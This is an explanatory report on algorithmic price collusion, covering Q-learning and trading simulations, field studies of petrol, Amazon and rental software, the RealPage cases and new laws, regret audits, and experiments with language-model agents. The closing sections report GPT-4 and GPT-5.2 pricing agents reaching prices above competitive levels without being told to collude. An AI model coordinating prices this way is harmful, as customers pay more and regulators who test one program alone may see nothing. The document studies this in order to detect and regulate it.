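Outsiders mostly have to rely on a firm's own account of what its software does. Researchers who build their own pricing programs can look up what each program would do in any situation, including situations that never arose, and can rerun a market thousands of times with one thing changed. Economists have used such simulations to ask whether programs can learn *tacit collusion*, in which rivals' reactions to one another keep prices high without any agreement. Most of these simulations use a learning method called Q-learning.

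### How Q-learning works

Q-learning is a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with one number for each action it could take in each situation, or *state*. The number estimates the total profit, now and later, from taking that action. Usually the program takes the action with the highest number, but sometimes it picks one at random to gain experience of it. This random exploration fades over time. After each action, the program updates a single number:

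new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × highest estimate in the new state)

The learning rate, α, sets the weight of the latest experience. The discount factor, δ, sets how much future profits count. If δ is 0.9, a profit in the next period counts 90% as much as the same profit now.

Suppose two shops can each charge a high or a low price, and one shop's profit per period is as follows:

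| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
| Shop charges high | 10 | 2 |
| Shop charges low | 14 | 6 |

In any one period, a shop earns more by charging the low price, whatever its rival does. Two shops that ignored the future would therefore both charge the low price and earn 6 each. If both charged the high price, they would earn 10 each.

Suppose the state is the two shops' last prices, the learning rate α is 0.1 and the discount factor δ is 0.9. Both shops have been charging the high price. The program's table lists a value of 80 for charging the high price again and 85 for a cut, so the program cuts its price and earns 14. If the rival then charges the low price permanently, the program can earn at most 6 a period, which is worth 60 after discounting. Once the table reflects that, the update lowers the estimate for a cut to 0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × (14 + 0.9 × 60) = 83.3. After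 four such cuts the estimate is 79.2, which is below 80, so the program chooses the high price. If the rival never reacted, the program could earn 14 every period, worth 140 after discounting, and the first update would raise the estimate to 90.5.

The program learns only that a price cut in this state tends to lead to poor profits, and its update rule does not refer to any rival.

### Two firms, 15 prices and 850,000 periods

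*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates a market in which two such programs compete. Their products are partial substitutes, and each unit costs 1 to supply. When both firms charge the competitive price, about 1.47, neither can earn more in that period by changing its own price. The monopoly price, which maximises their joint profit, is about 1.92. The programs choose simultaneously from 15 prices covering slightly more than this range. Each program stores only the last period's two prices, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 possible states. Its table holds one number for each of the 15 prices in each state, or 3,375 in total.

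The researchers considered a program to have finished learning when its preferred price in every state had stayed the same for 100,000 periods. With mid-range settings, both programs reached this point after an average of 850,000 periods. Each experiment consisted of 1,000 separate runs.

They measured the outcome with a profit-gain index:

index = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

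The index measures how much profit exceeds the competitive level, as a share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit, so it ranges from 0 under competition to 1 under a perfect cartel. Under the experiment's demand formula, each firm earns about 0.223 per period at the competitive price and 0.337 at the monopoly price. A profit of 0.320 therefore gives an index of 0.097 ÷ 0.114, or 85%, which was the average in the main experiment. Other learning settings gave averages between 70% and 90%.

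An index of 85% corresponds to prices less than 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, because profits change little as prices approach the monopoly level. Many pairs settled on a price of 1.78, where the index is about 87% but the price is only about two-thirds of the way. At that price, customers pay about 21% more than under competition.

The index fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four. The competitive price is not one of the 15 available prices, and rounding it up to the next one gives an index of about 12%. The index was only slightly higher than that for programs without memory, and only 16% when δ was 0.35. Calvano and his co-authors took these low figures as a sign that learned reactions were keeping prices high, since a program that cannot remember a price cut cannot respond to it.

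### What happened after a forced price cut

Calvano and his co-authors took programs that had finished learning and forced one to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its own price in the next period, and then both prices gradually returned to their old level, usually within five to seven periods. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the other program dropped its price to about 1.54. In more than 95% of cases, the program that cut first made less profit than if it had kept its price unchanged. The researchers concluded that the programs had learned to punish a price cut and then return to higher prices. Many economists use the word "collusion" only for high prices sustained by this kind of reward and punishment.

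In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs and got the same high prices and the same response to a forced price cut. They then forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 of the pairs, the rival cut its price, and prices then recovered as before. A scheme for keeping prices high has no obvious need to punish an increase, although some punishment rules respond to any change. In about nine out of ten pairs, all 225 states led back to the same prices or the same cycle of prices, so prices would have returned after any disturbance.

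Calvano and his co-authors argued against this kind of explanation because, after a small forced cut, both programs lowered their prices further before raising them. That seemed odd for a system merely returning to its earlier prices. But low prices also followed the forced increase, so the programs may pass through low prices on the way back whatever the cause.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the most profitable long-run strategy against each program's fixed table. On average, it would have earned 17.5% more than the strategy that program's partner was using. A one-period price cut is not profitable, but a longer plan that accounts for the other program's reactions usually is. The programs never found such a plan because their exploration had faded.

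Other researchers still accept the punishment account. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) treats the learned strategies as a system of punishments and proposes to prevent high prices by dismantling it. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning programs can sustain high prices with or without punishment, so theory alone cannot show whether punishment sustains them in this market. The case against the punishment account looks stronger here, because the new study checked the best possible strategy, while the original study mainly checked brief price cuts.

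### Earning more by trading less

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) applies Q-learning to a simulated financial market. The programs trade as speculators and are given the asset's value. They trade alongside *noise traders*, whose orders are unrelated to that value, and investors who ignore news and buy whenever the price looks low by past standards. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total of the speculators' and noise traders' orders.

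Speculators collude by trading less, rather than by charging more as shops do. Suppose an asset is worth $13 when the public expects $10, and each share bought raises the price by one cent. Two competing speculators would buy 100 shares each, pushing the price to $12 and earning $100 apiece. If they formed a cartel, they would buy only 75 each, pushing the price to $11.50 and earning $112.50 apiece. The price would then reflect only half of the good news instead of two-thirds. But if one member bought 110 shares while the other still bought 75, the one who bought more would earn $126.50 and the other $86.25.

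In the simulations, the programs learned to avoid trading aggressively, although they could not communicate. When there was little noise, they learned a *price-trigger* strategy. An unexpectedly large price move suggests that somebody traded too much, and the programs respond by trading aggressively, which lowers everyone's profits. Economists described a similar strategy for cartels of human-run firms in the 1980s.

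When there was a lot of noise, the price revealed too little about who had traded too much. Dou and his co-authors prove that fully rational speculators could not sustain a price-trigger scheme in such a market. The programs still traded cautiously, because of a flaw in how they learned. Large orders have more variable results. If a program places one and noise traders happen to move the price against it, its estimate for that order falls and it switches to another. It may never try the large order again, so the estimate can stay too low. Overestimates caused by good luck don't last as long, because the program keeps placing the same order until its results average out. Over many periods, bad luck leads the programs to abandon aggressive strategies that would have been profitable. The researchers call this over-pruning, or "artificial stupidity".

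Goldstein, in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for a European Central Bank conference, reports that the programs colluded when noise was low or high, but not in between. Both forms of collusion made the market less liquid and its prices less informative. But reducing noise strengthens collusion that relies on price triggers and weakens collusion that comes from over-pruning. A regulator who saw only the high profits would therefore not know whether reducing noise would help.

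### Programs that plan ahead

The programs in that study react to past results. In a second paper, the same three researchers gave the speculators a planning module that estimates how today's trades will affect later opportunities. They also added trend-followers, who buy because the price has been rising and sell because it has been falling.

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) gives two reasons why coordination is harder in this market. Once a large bubble has formed, each speculator wants to sell before the others. If a speculator stops cooperating early and no large bubble forms, the others have little chance to punish it. The programs still learned to coordinate. When good news arrived, they bought heavily together, and trend-followers pushed the price up further. The programs then sold together, at the trend-followers' expense. The same method worked in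 reverse after bad news. Goldstein (2026) describes the end of such a bubble as a "crash-like reversal".

This happened when trend-following was strong. The speculators' early trades would look innocent in a trading record, since good news is an ordinary reason to buy. An investigator would have to show that they bought more than the news justified, which would require a good estimate of the asset's true value.

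### Slow learning and identical learners

One objection is that this learning takes too long to matter. If shops changed prices every five minutes, 850,000 periods would take about eight years. Calvano and his co-authors reply that profits begin to rise long before learning ends, and that firms could train programs in simulations first. Their own results weaken the second reply. When they paired programs from different runs, the index fell from 85% to about 20%. The new pairs learned to raise prices again in less than a tenth of the original time, but in a real market this relearning would be at their owners' expense.

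Trading is faster, but the learning in Dou and colleagues' experiments also took longer, between 20 million and 50 billion periods. At one period per millisecond, the lower figure would take about five and a half hours of non-stop trading and the higher about 19 months. Even the lower figure may be too low, because each period in their model ends by revealing the asset's value, which real markets do not do every millisecond. Slow learning may be less of an obstacle for other kinds of software. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) reports that agents built on language models reach high prices quickly.

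Another objection is that the competing programs are too alike. Dou and his co-authors gave all their speculators the same algorithm and settings. They say this similarity helps collusion but is not essential, and they argue that real firms may also end up with similar systems, for example by building on the same underlying models. In one version of their experiment, the programs could choose how sophisticated their learning would be. Sometimes they all settled on less advanced learning, even though any one of them could have gained by upgrading alone. Staff at a real trading firm might notice that opportunity and upgrade.

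The results also depend on the design of the market. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso increased the number of available prices from 15 to 100 and kept the length of training the same. The average price fell from 64% of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels to 24%. Calvano and his co-authors had reported a profit-gain index of 70% with 100 prices. Part of the difference arises because the first figure measures prices and the second measures profits, but a price 24% of the way up would give a profit-gain index of only about 37%. Different training rules may account for the rest. Collusion was also harder when a rival entered and left the market at random, and Calvano's index fell below 60%.

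### Learning from prices nobody charged

The most serious criticism of these simulations is that a Q-learning program updates its estimate only for the price it charged. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes studied programs that also calculated what every other price would have earned. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that when such programs were set to maximize only current profit, prices fell to the competitive level.

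The two-price example shows why. An ordinary program might try the high price while its rival is also charging the high price, and earn 10, then try the low price after the rival has switched to low, and earn 6. It would rate the high price as more profitable, although the difference came from the rival's price. A program that compared both of its prices against the same rival price would rate the low price higher, because it earns 14 instead of 10 when the rival's price is high, and 6 instead of 2 when the rival's price is low.

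Abada and Lambin similarly trace high prices to inadequate exploration. Den Boer and colleagues show that strategies that are neither punishments nor the best available can produce the well-known pattern of a price cut, a reaction and a recovery. They argue that researchers would have to check every possible departure from the strategy to rule this out.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues respond in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the programs in Asker and his co-authors' study explored mechanically, and that programs which explore at random do learn genuine collusion. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso used random exploration and still found profitable strategies that the programs had missed. Dou and his co-authors argue that a program needs an accurate model of the market to calculate what an untried action would have earned. A shop with good sales data might have such a model, but a speculator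 who cannot tell informed orders from noise probably would not.

This dispute matters for how long high prices would last. If punishment sustains them, a cleverer rival has nothing to gain by cutting its price, but if they come from poor learning, a firm with better software could undercut the others and profit. Calvano and his co-authors expected firms to drop software that missed large profits. Until firms do, customers pay the same high price in either case. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) explains that some economists therefore focus on the price and not on the strategy behind it.

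### Whether the programs would behave the same outside the laboratory

Experiments on people always raise the question of *external validity*, whether the results hold outside the laboratory. Goldstein argues that this is less of a worry when the subjects are AI programs, because the programs have no information about whether they are in an experiment. He considers the results "quite credible" as a guide to real markets.

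He is right about a Q-learning program, which contains only a table of numbers and cannot behave differently because someone is watching. But for the results to apply to real markets, the simulated market must resemble a real one and real firms must use similar programs. Small changes to the simulations have large effects on the results. Dou, Goldstein and Ji call their own study a qualitative proof of concept and say that trading firms may not rely on Q-learning. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* finds no evidence that Q-learning is widely used in pricing either. Goldstein also notes that no available data show which traders use which algorithms, so researchers cannot yet check his simulations against real trading.

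Some field evidence is consistent with the simulations. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations, which found that margins rose after two local rivals both adopted pricing software, but not after only one did. The simulations are best read as showing that harmful coordination can arise without anyone planning it, but they provide little evidence of how often it does.

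### Nothing for an investigator to find

Calvano and his co-authors write that their programs "leave no trace whatever of concerted action". The lawsuits against Google uncovered its secret auction practices because employees had designed them and written about them. If two firms' programs learned to keep prices high, there might be no such documents, and the firms' managers might not know. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion makes no sense without agreement or intent. This is a fair objection to the word, and competition law generally does require an agreement, but customers lose the same amount whether or not the high prices are called collusion.

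These simulated markets are about as open to inspection as a market of learning programs could be. Researchers can see every price and every number in the programs' tables, and they can rerun any moment with one price changed. Yet six years after the first results, they still disagree about why prices stay high. They can reconstruct what the programs did from the complete records, but explaining it has taken a long series of further experiments.

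Calvano and his co-authors suggest that competition authorities could demand firms' pricing programs and test them in a replica of the market, which they could not do with human managers. But the authorities would need every competing firm's program. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested trained programs against simple scripted opponents, prices averaged only about 16% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, compared with 67% when the same programs faced the partners they had trained with. An authority that tested one firm's program on its own would probably see nearly competitive prices and clear the firm.

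## Prices in real markets, and the law on pricing software

Field studies test whether pricing software raises prices in real shops as it can in simulations. Sellers usually keep their pricing methods secret, so outsiders seldom know which of them use the software. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets*, give this as a key reason why evidence from real markets was missing for so long. Researchers have had to infer who uses the software from movements in public prices, or piece it together from press releases.

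### Amazon sellers that behave like programs

In *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace*, Chen, Mislove and Wilson recorded the prices of 1,641 best-selling products every 25 minutes, in the autumn of 2014 and again in August and September 2015. They checked whether each seller's price rose and fell with the lowest rival price, the second lowest, or Amazon's own. They counted a seller as algorithmic if its price had a correlation of at least 0.7 with one of these and had changed at least 20 times.

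They found 543 such sellers, only 2.4% of all sellers but 38% of those that had changed a price 20 times or more. When they required only ten changes, the number rose to 918, and they had no list of actual software users to check which figure was more accurate. The method finds only programs that follow rivals' prices, so it would miss one that set prices from stock levels or demand forecasts. It would also wrongly include a person who copied the cheapest rival's price by hand.

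Following the lowest price did not always make products cheap. One seller sometimes went as low as $12, but charged up to 40% more most of the time because its rivals' prices were high enough for it to do so. Sellers with software also won the "Buy Box", the featured offer through which 82% of Amazon's sales went, more often than other sellers at almost every position in Amazon's ranking. They often won it without having the lowest price, probably because they had more customer feedback. The study cannot show that the software caused this, since busy, well-run sellers may be more likely to buy it.

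### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known evidence on competition comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024). Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, but no public record shows which stations bought it. The researchers looked for sudden changes in how often each station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if the sharpest changes in at least two of these four measures fell within the same four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017, according to a summary by two of the same researchers, also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023).

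Comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station might buy software when it expects business to improve. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, which they used as a stand-in for the brand's decision to support the software. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%, which would be 1.2 cents a litre for a station earning 8 cents. The method assumes that a brand's headquarters did not change anything else that affected margins at the same time.

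The effect depended on local competition. Margins did not rise at stations with no nearby rival, which could already charge as much as local customers would pay. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, and they rose by almost 40% compared with markets where none had. If the software had merely forecast demand better, it should have raised margins at the stations without rivals too.

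In the markets where every station had adopted pricing software, stations became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow an increase. Immediate matching removes most of the reason to cut prices, because a cut that a rival matches within minutes probably won't attract enough extra drivers to pay for itself. The matching resembles the reaction to a forced price cut in the simulations by Calvano and his co-authors, but simple price-matching rules would produce it too. The researchers could not see the programs and do not know whether neighbouring stations used the same one.

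Germany publishes petrol prices almost as they change, to help drivers find cheap fuel. This data made the study possible, but it also lets each station's software track its rivals' prices continuously. Publishing prices can therefore help sellers coordinate as well as help outsiders study the market.

### Higher prices from speed alone

Software can also raise prices without learning to coordinate. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, studied hourly prices for seven brands of allergy medicine at five large online retailers. Each retailer changed prices at regular intervals, some much more often than others. The faster retailers appeared to use automatic rules based on rivals' prices.

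An example shows why unequal speed matters. Two shops sell similar products that cost them nothing to supply. Each sells 120 units a day, minus 10 for every dollar of its own price, plus 8 for every dollar of its rival's. If they choose prices at the same time, each charges $10. Suppose instead that one shop sets its price once a week, while the other uses software that responds at once. The software's most profitable rule is to charge $6 plus 40% of the slow shop's price. The slow shop knows that its rival will partly follow any increase, so it loses fewer customers by raising its price. Its best price is now $12.35.

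| | Slow shop's price | Fast shop's price | Slow shop's daily profit | Fast shop's daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once | $10.00 | $10.00 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Fast shop responds | $12.35 | $10.94 | $1,038 | $1,197 |
| Cartel | $30.00 | $30.00 | $1,800 | $1,800 |

Both prices rise, although neither shop punishes the other or gives up profit to coordinate. Prices stay far below the cartel level. The fast shop gains more, so the slow shop has a reason to buy software too. If both then set prices at the same time, the price in this example would return to $10, but two programs that respond to each other could produce a different result.

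This mechanism may also explain high margins in markets with pricing software, though it does not fit the German results neatly, since margins there rose when all the stations had adopted the software, but not when only one had.

### Rents that respond to demand, and to other landlords

US landlords often hire management companies to run their apartment buildings, and many of these companies use software that recommends a rent for each vacant apartment. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) used archived conference surveys, software companies' announcements and social media to identify which companies used it. They matched this information to rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By the end of that period, managers used the software for about a quarter of the buildings and a third of the apartments in the data. The software was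 nearly always YieldStar or Lease Rent Options (LRO), both owned by RealPage after 2017.

They first found that during the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings that used the software charged lower rents and had fewer empty apartments than similar buildings nearby. During the recovery, buildings that used it charged higher rents and had more vacancies. A landlord who is slow to notice falling demand keeps asking for last year's rent while apartments stand empty, so responding faster can help both landlords and tenants. If the software had only coordinated landlords, it should have raised rents in the recession too.

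Retailers' experience also suggests that these programs are good at their ordinary job. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (2026) describes an online retailer that tested algorithmic discounts against manual ones, then had the algorithm set most of the discounts in its sales campaigns. But the tests measured the company's performance, which can improve either because it serves customers better or because it charges them more.

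For rents, Calder-Wang and Kim tried to separate the two. The difference depends on how many tenants the software assumes a landlord will lose by raising the rent. In their estimates, a building that alone raises its rent by 1% loses about 3.3% of its demand, mostly to other buildings. If all the large apartment buildings in the data do the same together, they lose only about 1.3%. Software that uses the first figure recommends a competitive rent, while software that uses a figure for its customers as a group recommends one closer to a cartel's.

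They had no access to RealPage's code, so they tested whether actual rents better fitted each landlord maximising its own profit or all users of the same product maximising their joint profit. They used a model of how tenants choose apartments to calculate the markup under each assumption, then subtracted it from the rent to estimate what it costs to run the building. Under the correct assumption, the unexplained part of those costs should be unrelated to outside factors that affect only demand. The joint-profit assumption fitted significantly better for users of each product before RealPage bought LRO. They found no significant sign of coordination between users of different products.

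The paper estimates the extra markup at about $25 per apartment per month in 2019. Across 4.2 million apartments, that is about $105 million a month, or $1.26 billion a year. The paper gives $1.5 billion a year, which does not match its monthly figure. The markup grew as the software spread. In Seattle in 2009, when few buildings used the software, it lowered rents quickly as demand fell. This outweighed any effect of coordination, and users charged less than other landlords. By 2019, coordination was adding much more to rents there.

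Other estimates differ widely. In *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), White House economists also tried to isolate the cost of coordination. They put it at $70 a month for each apartment in a building that used the software, or more than $3.8 billion in total in 2023, according to NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*. By contrast, Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol argue in an article published by PYMNTS that landlords have little to gain from coordinating when buildings are nearly full, because a full building cannot take the tenants its rival drives away and so offers little competition even without coordination.

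The joint-profit test also depends on its model of tenants and costs, and sharing information can change rents even if nobody colludes. In a preliminary draft, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) try to separate the effects of information sharing from those of collusion. The recession result is the more secure of Calder-Wang and Kim's findings because it comes from a direct comparison of buildings and needs fewer assumptions about how landlords behave.

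People can also weaken coordination by ignoring the software. In an experiment in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants chose whether to let an algorithm set their prices. In one version, prices were higher at first but fell in later rounds as people overrode the algorithm or undercut it. Calder-Wang and Kim cite a report that property managers accept 80% to 90% of recommended rents, so they seem to override less than the participants did.

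### Why the law looks for an agreement

The main US law against price fixing, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. A high price is legal on its own, and so is watching a rival and matching its price. The two shops in the example above would not break this law, and their customers would have no claim. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms Consumer Harm and Regulatory Response* (2022) treats the harm to such customers as a distinct form, since it can arise in markets that are legally competitive.

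There are practical reasons for requiring an agreement. Clark and Ershov point out that it is hard to tell whether collusion caused a high price, and that when people coordinate, the rule they follow exists only in their heads. Messages between rivals are much easier to prove. A court would also struggle to write an order against merely reacting to a competitor's prices, because it would have to tell a shop to ignore them.

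If people agree to fix prices and then use software to carry out the agreement, the software makes no legal difference. Chen and his co-authors mention that US prosecutors had already brought a successful case against sellers who used algorithms to fix prices on Amazon. Cases are more difficult when each seller deals only with the same software supplier. Lawyers call this arrangement *hub-and-spoke*, with the supplier as the hub and the sellers as the spokes. To prove a price-fixing conspiracy among the sellers, a plaintiff normally has to show that they also agreed with one another, for example by joining on the understanding that their rivals would do the same.

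### The RealPage cases

Renters began suing RealPage and large landlords in 2022, after a ProPublica investigation published that year, and the US Justice Department sued in August 2024. They alleged that landlords gave RealPage confidential data on rents and occupancy, and that its software used the data to recommend rents to their competitors. According to ProPublica, prosecutors said one landlord had told RealPage that it started raising rents within a week of adopting the software and had raised them by more than 25% within 11 months. This does not show what the landlord would have charged without the software. A lawyer for RealPage said its use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies, which is consistent with Calder-Wang and Kim's findings for the recession.

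The Justice Department and RealPage announced a settlement in November 2025. Fenwick's *DOJ’s RealPage Settlement* explains that RealPage's software may use only a landlord's own data and public information when it recommends a rent. The company may still train its models on competitors' confidential data if the data is at least 12 months old, about the length of a normal lease. Real Estate News (2025) reports that RealPage must also remove or redesign features that limit price decreases, and may not use models that cover an area smaller than a state. A monitor will check compliance for three years, according to Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing* (2025). RealPage paid no penalty and admitted no wrongdoing. The Justice Department (2025) noted that the terms still needed court approval after a public comment period.

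A critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'* said the deal gives "a green light to algorithmic price-fixing across the economy". That seems too strong, given the deal's limits on data. But the settlement rests on the assumption that confidential data caused most of the harm, and the evidence for that is mixed. According to the government's complaint, which Calder-Wang and Kim quote, LRO needed less of competitors' private data than YieldStar did. Yet their test favoured the hypothesis that users priced to maximise joint profit about as clearly for LRO as for YieldStar. They also suggest that software could recommend high rents by accident, for example by estimating demand for a group of buildings and treating the result as the demand for one. Restricting confidential data would not correct that error.

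The renters' case also ended in a settlement. Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that the court approved it in October 2026. The official claims website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, lists the amount as $359,925,000, for people who rented at any time during a period of about seven years. That equals about three and a half months of the extra rent that Calder-Wang and Kim estimated for 2019. The companies denied the allegations, and the court never decided whether using the same software amounted to an agreement.

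### Las Vegas hotels and Amazon's Project Nessie

In August 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a case about shared pricing software brought by guests of Las Vegas hotels. The hotels used software sold first by Rainmaker, which had also owned LRO, and later by Cendyn. The guests had by then dropped their claim that the hotels conspired with one another, and argued instead that each hotel's contract with Cendyn restrained trade. The court disagreed because the contracts left the hotels free to set their own prices. The guests also had not alleged that the software shared one hotel's confidential data with another.

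Under the ruling, competitors do not break the law merely by buying the same pricing tool. A case involving pooled data or an alleged understanding among rivals would raise different issues. The court did not have to decide whether the hotels' prices were too high.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is suing Amazon under a different law. Its 2023 complaint describes a secret pricing system called Project Nessie, which predicted when other online shops would follow a price increase. According to the FTC, Amazon raised prices where it expected others to follow and kept them high once they had, which earned it more than $1 billion. The FTC also says Amazon turned the system off during busy periods that attracted public attention, such as its Prime Day sales, and then turned it back on. Amazon says the FTC mischaracterises the tool. It says it used Nessie to stop price matching from driving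 prices unsustainably low, and abandoned it years ago.

If the FTC is right, Amazon was exploiting the same kind of reaction as the slow shop in the example, which profits from raising its price because its rival's software partly follows the increase. No rival had to agree to this or even know about it, so the FTC relies on its power to stop "unfair methods of competition", which does not require an agreement. A judge allowed the claim to proceed in 2024 and later set a trial for February 2027. Price data alone could hardly prove the claim, because an outsider would have seen only Amazon raising a price and other shops following, as happens whenever costs go up. The case therefore also depends on evidence such as Amazon's internal records, which can show whether it predicted that response and raised the price because of it.

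### New laws in California and New York

In October 2025 both states passed laws aimed at shared pricing software. California's Assembly Bill 325 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to all industries. It covers any pricing method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data, public or confidential. It bans using or supplying such a method as part of a conspiracy, and coercing anyone to adopt the price the method recommends. It also makes cases easier to start, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. A companion law raised the maximum criminal fine for a company from $1 million to $6 million.

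Under this law, two Amazon sellers may still buy the same repricing software and let it read each other's public prices. Doing so becomes illegal if they have agreed to coordinate or if somebody forces them to accept the software's prices. The law does not cover programs that learn high prices separately, as in the simulations, because the sellers share no software.

New York's law applies only to housing, but it goes further. It restricts software that collects information from two or more landlords, analyses it and recommends rents or other lease terms. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly uses such software can be treated as having made an illegal agreement, even without any contact with other landlords. RealPage sued in November 2025 to block the law, arguing that it violates free speech by restricting advice based on public information. The law took effect on 15 December 2025.

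Another New York law, in force since November 2025, requires many sellers to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. The notice does not show how the seller's software responds to competitors.

### An audit of one seller's records

In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), computer scientists propose a test for collusion based on *regret*, the extra profit a seller could have made by charging different prices while its rivals' prices stayed the same. Regret should be low in a competitive market, where sellers would already have switched to the more profitable price, and high in a successful cartel, where each member could have gained by undercutting the others. The test would not require proof of an agreement or access to anyone's code.

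Suppose the two shops from the earlier example both charge the cartel price of $30 and earn $1,800 a day. Either shop could have earned $3,240 by charging $18 while its rival stayed at $30, so its regret is $1,440 a day. An auditor could calculate this without knowing why the price was $30. If both shops charge $10, neither could have earned more by changing its price, and their regret is zero.

The test uses a strict form of regret called *calibrated regret*. The auditor groups the records by the price the seller charged, then checks whether another price would have earned more in each group. A weaker version would compare the seller's earnings with what a single fixed price would have earned over the whole period. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) show in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* that a program can pass the weaker version even if a rival can manipulate it into charging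 high prices.

A seller's records do not normally show what it would have sold at prices it never charged. The proposed audit needs this information, which a program can collect by occasionally trying other prices. The 2024 paper shows that a seller can adapt any low-regret program to do this with only a small loss of time and profit. A seller whose regret is below a set limit will then probably pass, and one whose regret is at least twice the limit will probably fail. The refined version assumes the highest regret consistent with the data, so a seller cannot pass just by leaving the auditor uncertain.

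This approach avoids the dispute over whether programs punish each other or just learn badly, because either would show up as regret. It also uses records from the real market, so the auditor does not have to test a program in isolation. But an honest seller with poor software could also fail the audit. Hartline and his co-authors suggest treating failure itself as a violation, which would make sellers responsible for their software's mistakes.

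A seller can cheat by overstating its costs. If a shop in the $30 cartel claimed that each unit cost it $24, then $30 would look like its best price and its regret would fall to zero. The auditor would have to check the claim against the shop's invoices, which is harder when costs include staff time or the value of keeping an apartment empty for a better tenant.

The test also gives an awkward result when the shops differ only in speed. The fast shop's software always chooses the best response to its rival, so the shop has no regret and passes. The slow shop, which doesn't have the software, charges $12.35. With its rival's price held at $10.94, it could have earned about $39 more a day by charging $10.38, so it would fail if the limit were strict enough for either shop to fail.

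## Experiments with markets of language-model agents

The Q-learning programs in the pricing simulations started with no prior knowledge and needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle on a price. An agent built on a large language model starts with what the model learned from its training text, and its owner can instruct it in a paragraph of plain English. Researchers have tested such agents in small artificial markets since late 2023. Models change quickly, so a finding about GPT-4 may not hold for the agents that companies now let buy, pay and trade.

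### High prices from plain instructions

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reused the two-seller market of Calvano and his co-authors, where the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. Their main experiment, run in December 2023 and January 2024, used GPT-4. In each of 300 periods, an agent saw its cost, a price ceiling, both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, and its own sales and profits. It then set a price and wrote a short plan for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no suggestion of collusion.

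The researchers tried two versions of the instructions, which differed only in a few closing lines. One told the agent to avoid anything that would undermine profitability. The other reminded it that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Over 21 runs of each version, both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. The reminder gave the agents no new information, since agents with the first version said yes every time the researchers asked them whether undercutting sells more.

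The researchers tried to bring prices down by adding to the second version of the instructions that early profit is better than late profit. In theory, sellers who care less about the future find high prices harder to sustain. But the average price barely moved, from 1.689 to 1.685, and price wars came up more often in the agents' plans than before.

The wording of agents' instructions also affected their profits in auctions. Two agents bid repeatedly for an item that both valued equally, and the winner paid its own bid, as in many advertising auctions. On average, each agent earned 11.5% of the item's value per auction when the instructions mentioned that lower bids mean higher profits, and 0.6% when they mentioned that higher bids win more often.

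In February 2026 Fish and her co-authors repeated the pricing experiment with GPT-5.2, using only the first version of the instructions. Prices averaged 1.79, and profits were about 43% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. If both sellers had kept their prices at 1.79, that figure would have been about 89%, so prices must have varied considerably between sellers, runs or periods. The newer model still set prices above the competitive level, but it profited less from doing so than the earlier model had.

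### Whether the written plans explain the prices

These agents write down their plans, which could make them easier to understand than a Q-learning program's table of numbers, but only if the plans affect the prices. To test this, Fish and her co-authors returned to early moments in finished runs and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent's next price rose by 0.039 on average. When they inserted a plan to undercut the competitor, it fell by 0.038. They also erased the agent's other notes each time, but that alone could hardly have moved prices in both directions.

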